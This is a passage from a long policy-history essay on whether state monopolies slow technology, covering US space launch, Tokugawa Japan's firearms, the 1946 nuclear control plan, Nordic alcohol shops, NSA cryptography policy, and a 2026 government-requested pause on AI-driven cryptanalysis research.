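There is also a serious case that the merger's benefits outweighed its harms. Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026), in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, studied 1,934 government launches around the world between 1985 and 2024. They found that doubling a rocket's flights over the previous two years raised its chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 96%. For a $1 billion satellite, a typical figure in the FTC staff's letter, that is worth about $13 million a launch. Their model suggests that the merger left the government better off than if the FTC had blocked it. The result depends on the assumption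 that each Atlas flight also made the Delta more reliable, and some of its cost figures come from industry sources because the companies do not publish them.

In December 2013 the Air Force committed to buying 35 rocket cores from ULA over five years. SpaceX sued in April 2014, arguing that the Air Force should have let it compete, and settled in January 2015 after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to bids. The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket that May, and SpaceX won its first military contract under the programme in 2016 at a price about 40% below ULA's.

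ULA then cut its prices by as much as a third. It had also begun developing a cheaper rocket, Vulcan. In the model by Su and colleagues, SpaceX's arrival doubles the probability that ULA will develop a new rocket. This fits the replacement effect, since without a competitor, a cheaper rocket would mostly have displaced sales that ULA already had. Congress also gave ULA a reason to develop Vulcan by restricting use of the Atlas V's Russian engines after Russia invaded Crimea in 2014.

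### What a kilogram costs

People often measure progress in launch by the cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit. The usual method divides the price of a whole rocket by the most it can carry:

| Vehicle | Dollars per kilogram | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | 41,000–51,000 | Pielke's cost per flight, in 2010 dollars, divided by a full load of 29,500 kg |
| Atlas V and Delta IV | 10,000–15,000 | Estimate by SpaceNexus, an unsigned industry website |
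| Falcon 9 | 2,720 | SpaceNexus; consistent with an older list price of $62 million and a load of 22,800 kg |

The figures for Atlas, Delta and Falcon, from SpaceNexus, are a rough guide. A Falcon 9 can lift 22,800 kg only if SpaceX throws away the booster, the large lower stage, but the list price is for a flight that recovers it. With recovery, it lifts about 17,500 kg, or about $3,800 per kilogram at a more recent list price of $67 million. The Shuttle figure is a cost to the government, while the others are prices to customers. The Shuttle also carried a crew, and NASA's standard assumption was that it would fly about three quarters full, which would raise its cost per kilogram by about a third.

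Customers who don't fill the rocket pay much more per kilogram. NASA analyst Moon Kim examined what the agency spent on 88 uncrewed missions between 1996 and 2024. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) reports that the average was $152,000 per kilogram in 2023 dollars. The cost rose by 2.8% a year after inflation, enough to double over the period, and Kim found no significant change after 2016, the year he gives for a new competitor's arrival. The cost of routine cargo flights to the space station did fall, by 1.9% a year between 2012 and 2022. Kim suggests that launch companies may keep their savings as profit, because NASA has to launch its missions whatever the price.

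World launch prices have still fallen. *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960* describes a study of 4,405 launches in which the average cost per kilogram fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, in 2024 dollars. Reusable rockets lowered SpaceX's own costs, but NASA has seen little of the saving. In 2025 the US Space Force awarded SpaceX five launches at an average of $143 million and ULA two at $214 million each, according to *Pentagon contract figures show ULA's Vulcan rocket is getting more expensive*. Both prices are far below the $422 million that the Air Force had expected to pay ULA for a launch in 2020, according to Morris (2017), *Is SpaceX Undercutting the Competition Even More Than Anyone Thought?* Competition therefore seems to have helped the military more than NASA.

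### Did the state end the delay it had caused?

The government also paid for much of SpaceX's early work. Su and colleagues report that NASA gave the company a $396 million development contract and then, in 2008, a $1.6 billion contract for deliveries to the space station, after the fourth launch of its first rocket succeeded. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, later said the company had been "running on fumes" and that a fourth failure would have put it out of business.

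This history is good evidence against blaming public money for the slow progress. The form of the contracts changed. NASA had owned the Shuttle and tried to move every customer onto it, but it paid SpaceX for deliveries and let the company own its rocket and sell launches to others. Having more than one government buyer also mattered. When the Air Force signed its long contract with ULA, SpaceX was already flying cargo for NASA. If a single agency had bought every American launch and chosen ULA, SpaceX might not have lasted long enough to compete.

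Central control could still do well in principle. Su and colleagues simulated a planner who chooses every launch for society's benefit. Leaving innovation aside, the planner did better than the market unless its production costs were at least 38% higher than the market's. But the model's planner has no vehicle of its own to defend, whereas NASA's case for the Shuttle depended on a high number of flights, which gave it a reason to draw customers away from other rockets.

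### How much did low demand matter?

Between 1970 and 1985, the market that American rockets served needed only about 7.5 Shuttle loads a year. By Hanushek's figures, the full cost would have been nearly $390 million a flight even if the Shuttle had carried every load. In 1979 NASA forecast 44 loads for 1985, but the actual number was about 12. The Shuttle's own problems explain part of the shortfall. However, in 1983 NASA was still forecasting 22 loads, and although customers still had time to order other rockets, few did.

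Public budgets set most of the demand for launches, though cheaper launches might have attracted more customers. Governments bought more than 80% of American launches between 1957 and 1982. Private demand was also weak when the market opened. By early 1986, 60% of communications satellite capacity was unused, and optical fibre was replacing satellites for some uses. The merger that formed ULA also followed the collapse of commercial forecasts in 2000, so the monopoly was partly a result of low demand.

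Demand does not explain everything, because the Shuttle policy left the country with almost no spare rockets in 1986, when customers were waiting. The resulting delay of about three years is the clearest harm from either monopoly. It is much harder to say how much sooner open competition would have produced cheap reusable rockets, since they pay off only if they fly often. SpaceX achieved frequent flights partly by becoming its own customer. By October 2025 it had launched more than 8,800 satellites for Starlink, its internet service, on well over 180 flights. Neither NASA nor ULA had a comparable business to fill its rockets.

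The Soviet Union shows that a state monopoly can launch often when the state wants many launches. In Su and colleagues' data, Soviet and Russian rockets accounted for 45% of government launches and American rockets for 21%, though Soviet satellites wore out sooner and had to be replaced more often.

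## Has a state used a monopoly to restrain something on purpose?

Most state monopolies that slowed a technology did so by accident, but a few governments have used a monopoly to limit something on purpose, or tried to. The most cited examples are Japan's control of firearms after 1600, a 1946 American plan to put dangerous nuclear work under one international owner, and the Nordic countries' state alcohol shops.

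A monopoly has to meet three conditions to count as a successful deliberate brake. The government must have wanted restraint and said so. The monopoly must have caused the restraint, rather than a tax, a treaty or a lack of customers. And people must have used less of the thing, or improved it more slowly, than they would have otherwise. Only the alcohol shops clearly meet all three.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

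Portuguese traders brought matchlocks, guns fired with a burning cord, to Japan in 1543. The country was in the middle of long civil wars, and Japanese smiths soon made copies in large numbers. The Tokugawa family eventually won the wars and ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868.

In 1607 the new government made the gunmaking town of Nagahama the only authorised centre for firearms and gunpowder. Its gunsmiths could not work in other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first reporting to the capital, Edo. A magistrate supervised them, and the government paid them a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that a shortage of orders would not tempt them into illegal sales. By about 1625 the town had 44 families of gunsmiths working under these rules. The monopoly was never complete, since some gunsmiths left for Sakai, another gunmaking town.

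Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made the case famous in his book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). *A Giant Step Back*, Watt's (1979) review of the book, summarises its argument. The samurai, Japan's warrior class, had spent their careers mastering the sword and resented peasants who could kill them with a gun after brief training. The government therefore made gunmaking a monopoly and allowed only a tiny output, and people gradually stopped using guns, until American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853. Perrin concluded that societies can control technology. Watt doubted that one episode in a feudal, closed country during a long peace could prove this.

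Historians of Japan make the more basic objection that the Japanese never gave up the gun. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their evidence. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain, a local lord's territory, had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In 1745 the 955 households on Shiiba mountain owned 436 hunting guns, and by 1836 they had 586. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639.

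Villagers used guns mainly to hunt and to scare boar and deer off their crops. Villages checked who could be trusted with one, and lords and villagers informally understood that neither would shoot at the other. Enomoto reports that the official rules dealt mostly with who could carry swords in public, and were meant to distinguish warriors from everyone else. The controls on gunsmiths were meant to keep defeated lords from rearming. Neither purpose required the government to hold back gun design.

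Gun production did not fall steadily either. Sakai's gunsmiths made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, decades after the controls began, because hunters and farmers wanted guns and could now get licences. Output fell to 500 a year or fewer around 1700, after the government extended its limits on civilian guns nationwide. Historians estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation during the period, most of them left over from the civil wars.

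Gun design, however, did stand still. The Japanese knew by 1643 of the flintlock, which uses a spark instead of a burning cord, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but the matchlock remained the standard weapon. The monopoly contributed, since gunsmiths needed official approval for their work and licensed owners passed old guns on to their heirs, but peace probably mattered more. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns became farm tools for villagers and ceremonial objects for the warrior class, and neither group needed a more effective weapon. Warriors wanted finely decorated guns that showed their rank.

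Foreign threats ended the restraint. Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War of 1839–42 had already alarmed some Japanese officials, and Perry's visit showed that Japan was vulnerable too. The University of Tokyo historian Toru Hoya recounts that the government planned in 1855 to make 10,000 modern guns at a new armoury, and that contracted gunnery teachers had made 8,000 by 1861. In 1865 the Satsuma domain, in the south-west, held a contest between old and new weapons. Matchlock experts mostly missed a metal plate 200 yards away, and their few hits left faint marks. An eleven-year-old boy with an American rifle sent every bullet halfway into the metal.

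Satsuma bought more than 6,500 foreign guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868, and then helped overthrow the Tokugawa government. So the restraint set Japan back two centuries without slowing the rest of the world, and Japan made up most of the lost ground in about fifteen years by buying what others had invented.

### The 1946 plan for nuclear energy

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 makes a careful argument for using a monopoly to restrain a technology on purpose. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it had promised to seek international control of them. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity agency, chaired the consultants. The best known of them was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

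*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected a treaty against atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. Peaceful and military nuclear work share most of their steps, since power reactors also make plutonium, a bomb material. A country could therefore do most of the work for a bomb legally, and the inspectors would have to guess its government's intentions.

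The consultants also doubted that inspectors could do the job. One type of uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors to check the staff as well as the instruments and accounts. Talented scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for bad faith, and inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognise a factory that worked on a new principle. Countries would suspect each other of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat first.

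Their alternative relied on the fact that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could also yield bomb material, but only with the help of uranium. Rich deposits of both were uncommon. An international authority that owned all the world's uranium and thorium, and every plant that turned them into explosive material, would therefore control every route to a bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the authority would also do all research on atomic explosives, while countries could still do other research and run the safer kinds of power reactor under its licences.

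Ownership by the authority would make cheating much easier to spot. Suppose countries legally run 50 reactors of a dangerous type, and one of them secretly supplies a bomb programme. An inspector who visits one of the 50 has a 2% chance of picking that reactor, and must then prove that someone is diverting the plutonium. If only the authority may run such reactors, any national reactor of that type is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light", and they wanted it to come on early enough for other countries to respond.

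The consultants did not want to slow nuclear science, and they thought any attempt to suppress inquiry would fail. They wanted the proposed authority to be a leader in the field, partly to attract good staff and partly to know how someone might cheat. Their plan was targeted, and would have slowed national bomb-making while speeding up medical and industrial uses.

The hardest part was getting from an American monopoly to an international one. The authority would take over mines first, then production plants and finally explosives, and the United States would release its knowledge in a similar order. Acheson's committee estimated that the first release might save a well-equipped country up to one year of a five-year bomb programme. The committee left open when the United States would stop making bombs. The consultants also wanted the United States to remain relatively secure if the plan collapsed.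 That was reasonable, but the Soviet Union would have had to give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs.

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments that no great power could veto. A few days later the Soviet Union proposed instead that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that haggling continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and that the UN commission closed in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants that countries own, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected. Far fewer countries have built bombs than could have, so the consultants may have been too pessimistic about inspection.

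Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. American and Soviet interests conflicted around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of studies that compare nuclear technology with AI, cites one that concluded the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance.

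Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical proposals can win serious official support when a technology looks catastrophic, but that this support can be cynical and brief. They found that secrecy and short-term politics got in the way, and that cooperation was risky for the country that was ahead. They warn against relying too much on how one episode ended. Some researchers have since proposed an international AI body on the 1946 model, though Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies develop most AI and that its supply chain is probably harder to control than uranium's.

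The plan proposed a monopoly with a clear aim, but nobody ever tried it. Its failure is much better evidence of how hard it is to create such an authority when a rival expects to catch up than of whether one could have policed the world's uranium.

### Nordic alcohol monopolies

Sweden set up Systembolaget in 1955 as a state company with the sole right to sell drinks stronger than 3.5% alcohol in shops. It has an explicit mandate to reduce the harm from alcohol, operates without a profit motive and reports to the health ministry, according to *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly*. Finland, Norway and Iceland also have state shops for stronger drinks. These shops hold down sales by being few, closing early and avoiding very low prices.

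A Swedish trial gives a rough idea of how much difference a retail monopoly makes. From 1 November 1967 to 14 July 1968, the government let ordinary grocers in the Gothenburg area and the county of Värmland sell strong beer, which only Systembolaget, the state retailer, had sold before. *Effects of increased alcohol availability during adolescence* reports that about 1,530 grocers got licences in an area that had 26 state shops. Sales of strong beer rose to ten times their level in the same months of the previous year.

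The trial changed the minimum age as well as the seller, since the state shops sold only to people aged 21 or over and the grocers could sell to anyone aged 16 or over. Some of the extra beer probably replaced other drinks, and some buyers may have come from neighbouring counties, so total drinking rose by much less than sales of strong beer. Even so, such a large increase is hard to explain unless the monopoly had been holding sales down. Finland let grocers across the country sell medium-strength beer from 1969, and drinking rose sharply. Sweden removed beer of that strength from its grocery shops in 1977.

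*The public-private decision for alcohol retail systems* estimates the effects of two possible changes in Finland, where grocers already sell weaker drinks. If Finland adopted a Swedish-style monopoly on everything above 3.5% alcohol, consumption of beer, cider and similar drinks of between 3.5% and 5.5% would fall by about 35%, including 14 percentage points because there would be fewer shops. If it instead let grocers sell everything, consumption of stronger drinks would rise by about 30%, including 16 percentage points because there would be more shops.

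These are predictions from a model that adds up the effects of prices, opening hours and shop numbers. If each effect instead applies to what is left after the others, the predicted fall is about 31% rather than 35%, which is still large for a rule about who may sell a drink.

The Finnish monopoly has had less control since 1 January 2004, when Finns became free to bring home practically unlimited alcohol from other EU countries for their own use without paying more tax. Estonia, a short ferry trip away with much cheaper alcohol, was about to join the EU. *Living Alone and Alcohol-Related Mortality* reports that the government responded by cutting alcohol taxes by an average of 33% that March. Consumption rose by about 10% in 2004 and stayed near the new level for several years. The state shops kept their monopoly, but they could no longer charge far more than shops in Estonia.

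Both governments have also loosened the rules. Finland raised the limit for grocery shops from 4.7% to 5.5% alcohol in 2018 (Uusitalo, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2022, *Changes in alcohol purchases from grocery stores*), and has since let them sell fermented drinks of up to 8%. Sweden drew up a law to let small producers sell directly to visitors. *Prevalence and gender‐specific correlates of hazardous and binge drinking*, which reviews these changes, cites evidence that the older restrictions had reduced drinking, alcohol-related disease and deaths. The monopoly seems to have worked as a brake, but that did not stop politicians from relaxing it.

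### Why invention is harder to restrain than drinking

A government that limits alcohol sales can define a drink by its strength and count the shops and the litres sold. If sales rise tenfold, officials will notice within months. But a government that wanted to prevent an invention would have to recognise it before anyone had made it. The consultants of 1946 could avoid this problem because every route to a bomb went through uranium.

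Partial success is also worth more when a monopoly aims to limit consumption than when it aims to prevent an invention. If smugglers supply a tenth of a country's alcohol, the monopoly still controls the rest and prevents much of the harm. But if ten laboratories could make an invention and a monopoly closes nine of them, the tenth may make it anyway, and others can then copy it. The US National Security Agency faced this difficulty when it tried to keep cryptography to itself, because a published method of encryption can spread anywhere. A monopoly may still delay an invention, which can be valuable, but it cannot undo one, whereas Sweden could end its beer trial after eight and a half months and go back to the old rules.

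Whether a monopoly restrains a product also depends on how the monopoly gets its income. The Tokugawa government paid its gunsmiths even when they made nothing, and Systembolaget has no profit to lose when people drink less. A monopoly that depends on sales will restrain a product only while doing so is good for business, as the British Post Office did with the telephone.

But a clear mandate and the right incentives do little against competition from abroad. Finland saw this with alcohol in 2004, when drinking rose 10%. The stakes are much higher with weapons, because a country that holds back may lose a war. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Japan is not a clear exception, because its government faced no serious foreign enemy for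 two centuries and began to rearm within two years of Perry's arrival.

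## Can a security agency keep cryptography to itself?

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's messages. Until the 1970s it had a near-monopoly on advanced methods of making and breaking codes (cryptography). According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), a small commercial market existed, but the government classified the most advanced methods and kept them mainly for military, diplomatic and intelligence use.

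No law forbade other people to invent codes, but the NSA had most of the experts and kept their work secret, and hardly anyone outside governments wanted to buy encryption. Post offices and AT&T held back rival services to protect their income, while the NSA wanted to hold back the technology itself. Wallerstein explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) that the government feared open research would give foreign governments codes that the NSA could not easily break. The research might also alert them to flaws in the codes they already used and help them attack American ones.

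### An invention made twice

With older codes, two people must share a secret key before they can communicate. If any two members of a group of 1,000 may want to talk privately, the group needs 499,500 keys, and someone has to deliver each one safely. With public-key encryption, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a second, private key, which alone can decrypt it. The group needs only 1,000 pairs of keys, and nobody has to deliver a secret key.

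Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published this idea in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed in 1977 with a practical system, RSA. Neither team knew that mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, had already invented both. The GCHQ papers date from 1970 onwards, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ kept them secret until December 1997, a month after the death of James Ellis, the mathematician who had the original idea.

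Secrecy kept the idea from the public for about six years, until the Stanford researchers worked it out for themselves, without a leak. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history written for the NSA, quotes an internal memo from October 1976 describing the method as "a 'SECRET' no longer".

The agencies had done little with their head start. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the first military device to use public keys, a secure telephone, appeared only in the 1980s. Around 1980, some NSA specialists still thought the method clumsy. One NSA department made and delivered secret keys for the whole government, so the replacement effect may have played a part, but the heavy computation that public keys require explains the delay at least as well.

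### The warning letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work. American law treated cryptography as a munition, and Meyer warned that publishing papers on it might break arms export rules. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein reports that a Senate committee concluded that he wrote the letter on his own initiative.

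Hellman and two graduate students were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman, writes that Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and said the university would defend Hellman in court, but could not pay his fine or go to prison for him. On the lawyer's advice, Hellman read the students' papers aloud while they stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action. The letter did not permanently stop any of this work, and it drew national press attention to the research, but it did cause a delay at MIT. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. According to Steven Levy's book *Crypto* (2001), MIT held back the mailing for some months while its lawyers looked into the matter.

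The secrecy orders of 1978 had legal force. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office told him that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. It gave no reason and did not say how long the order would last. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled telephone calls. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978, about two months after he received it, and the engineers' order in October.

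### Review by consent

Bobby Inman became the NSA's director in July 1977, and according to Corrigan-Gibbs he first sought a law restricting cryptographic research. The model was the Atomic Energy Act, which made some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The draft bill would have let a new board block publication for up to five years. Congress and President Jimmy Carter's staff wanted fewer military controls on trade and universities, and the NSA's own history calls the bill "dead on arrival".

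Inman then tried persuasion. A study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer proposed that authors send their papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. Authors could ignore the NSA's objections or appeal to a committee of five, only two of them chosen by the NSA's director. Davida, the group's one dissenter, thought the voluntary system might become compulsory.

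The voluntary review system began around 1981. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. The National Research Council reported that the review was still running in 1996, that the agency had asked for only a few changes, and that academic research had suffered no lasting harm. But Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system "fell apart" after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. Either way, it delayed very little. Wallerstein writes that the NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper that might slip through, and a voluntary system could not stop an author from publishing one without submitting it for review.

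The agency had more leverage over funding. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, let the NSA comment on grant proposals in cryptography. In the summer of 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested they talk to the NSA about funding instead. Adleman feared his work would end up classified. The NSF gave him the grant in December, but required him to report any results that might need to be secret and wait up to sixty days for a decision. MIT refused those terms for Rivest, and he did not get his grant until September 1981.

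That may be the longest delay that the NSA caused to a known piece of academic research, but it came too late to stop RSA, the most important one. The NSA had already approved the NSF grant that paid for RSA. According to the agency's own history, Rivest had described his project so broadly that its reviewers missed the danger. A government that wants to prevent an invention has to recognise it in advance, and even the NSA could not do so from a grant application.

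### Standards, Clipper and export controls

Corrigan-Gibbs argues that after these defeats the NSA relied on its influence over research funding and national standards. It had used standards this way before. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards chose an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). An attacker can always try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. The NSA wanted to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and it settled with IBM on 56. That left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try as a 64-bit key would have.

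Inman later explained that the agency wanted encryption strong enough to protect companies from their competitors, but not from a country determined to read their messages. The National Research Council found that some of the NSA's other changes made DES stronger against a form of attack that few people then knew about. DES also spread encryption, because banks and other businesses trusted it. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. A government that limits the quality of a technology may see it used more widely as a result.

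In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone based on DES, and officials feared that police would no longer be able to tap calls. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA encryption method. Copies of each chip's key would be held in escrow so that investigators with legal authority could decrypt calls. Almost every written comment was hostile, but the government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Clipper did displace DES in one product, AT&T's telephone. Few private customers wanted a telephone that let the government decrypt their calls, and the scheme had faded by the later 1990s.

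Export controls did more to limit the use of strong encryption. In the mid-1990s, American companies generally needed a munitions licence to export encryption with keys longer than 40 bits. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in more than two years. The rule did not apply to domestic sales, but a company that wanted to sell one version of its software worldwide had a reason to put the weak encryption in every copy.

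President Bill Clinton's administration moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000 it let companies export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a single review. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption by then, and American software companies complained that foreign competitors could sell it and they could not. PGP, a free encryption program released in 1991, had also spread around the world over the internet despite the controls, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was a form of protected speech.

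It is hard to say how long the export controls delayed the use of strong encryption. The rules were decades old, but they mattered little until ordinary people had a reason to encrypt anything, and most had none until the web arrived in the mid-1990s. So the delay was perhaps five years for foreign customers and some Americans. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that after the 1970s "there was no demand" for the new systems outside governments, so less foreign traffic became unreadable to the NSA than he had feared. Much of the slow adoption would therefore have happened without the NSA.

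Inman has since changed his mind. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he said he would now ask, given the same choice, how quickly strong encryption could reach private companies. Bomgardner, who had no reason to play down the agency's old fears, concludes that "the cryptologic world did not end" and that the NSA kept doing its job.

### The pause of 2026

AI companies have revived the old dispute because their models can now find weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026 such research was still being published openly, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results that affected no system in use. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was already moving to new encryption standards and attacks by AI would show which of them deserved trust.

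*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, by the Axios journalist VandeHei (2026), reports that the companies and the US government had begun private talks that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a government AI-testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken the encryption in general use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

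VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied with the pause, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three did, at the NSA's request. Geo News carried the Reuters report of 6 December as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source dates Anthropic's pause to October, and both say that Google's work came to a near standstill in November. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) also puts OpenAI's pause in November. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

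On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to the new standards. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks.

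The statement did not mention a pause, but it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies may have been politely objecting to a request they were already following.

According to Reuters, the NSA has since shown the companies proposed rules. People in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work would need government security clearances. The agency would see any significant finding first, and commercial users would be limited in using AI to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, notes that governments often require clearances for private staff on official projects but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

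### Will it work this time?

The NSA has already got more by asking than through the drafts, orders and letters of the 1970s. Hellman and his colleagues wanted to publish and needed little more than pencils and modest computers. But the leading AI work on cryptography depends on very large models owned by a few companies, which have many reasons to stay on good terms with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported the government's right to decide "who sees what when".

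The request has an obvious weakness, which is that it reaches only American companies. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, and he expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans cannot. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause has used up less than two thirds of the American lead in this field, because the companies have kept improving their models in general and could resume with better ones. But a pause of a year would probably let someone else do the research first.

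A short delay may be all the NSA needs. In the 1970s it wanted to keep good codes from the world indefinitely. This time a replacement exists, and every month before an adversary finds the same weaknesses gives people more time to adopt it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. Many governments and smaller companies will take much longer, so the weaknesses will remain dangerous after the leading companies have switched.

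The pause also slows useful work. If Green is right that AI attacks are the best test of the new standards, stopping the research means the world will adopt them with less evidence that they are sound. The proposed clearances would make this worse, because American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and one source told Reuters that some could lose access to their own work if it were classified. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that major companies and independent experts both argue that the controls would harm national security.

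The right to a first look raises a different problem, because the NSA both protects codes and breaks them. Soghoian said that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". If the NSA continues the research while the companies stop, discovery will not slow much, and the results will go to an agency that may prefer to use some of them. Its conduct so far is evidence against that concern, since it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected.

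VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He attributes the decisions only to the administration, although the LessWrong user interstice (2026), who reposted the article, took the NSA itself to have rejected the models. VandeHei does not name the models or give the reasons or legal authority for the decisions, and no other outlet had confirmed his account by 7 December.

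He still calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". This is reasonable for cryptography, because the companies disclosed a serious problem early and the government acted within months. His praise is harder to support for the model reviews, because outsiders can't check whether officials stopped dangerous models or only delayed useful ones, and the companies affected have said nothing.

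## Would a single government project slow AI?

The NSA slowed one branch of AI research by asking three companies to pause it. A single government project would restrict far more work, because every other American developer would have to stop training the most advanced models. The United States has no such project. People disagree about whether one would slow AI, and those who think it would are divided on whether the delay would be good.

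### How far state control had gone by December 2026

The American government has so far preferred soft nationalisation, growing state control over private AI companies through contracts, orders, reviews or shareholdings, without full ownership. The secret reviews of unreleased models that VandeHei described would be one example. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post had predicted something like this, expecting the government to take control of AI companies but not to merge them, partly because the incoming Trump administration believed a merger would slow progress.

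Government shareholdings are the newest part of this. Fortune (2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including Intel. In June 2026, NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported preliminary talks about taking stakes in AI companies too. OpenAI then proposed giving the government a 5% stake, which Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) values at about $42.6 billion. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Kyrylenko's *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (2026) reports that Trump was still considering such stakes on 1 November.

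Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, wants far more. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund. Sanders expects the fund to hold nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*), which implies that the taxed companies are worth about $14 trillion in total. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, so the tax would have to reach well beyond the specialist AI developers.

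Davidson and Hadshar doubt that AI development must end in a single project. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if revenue is more than double the cost of training, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government can also get what it needs for national security through defence contracts. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* adds that AI, unlike a bomb, may turn out to be an ingredient in thousands of products. Governments could then keep their military uses secret without controlling the whole industry.

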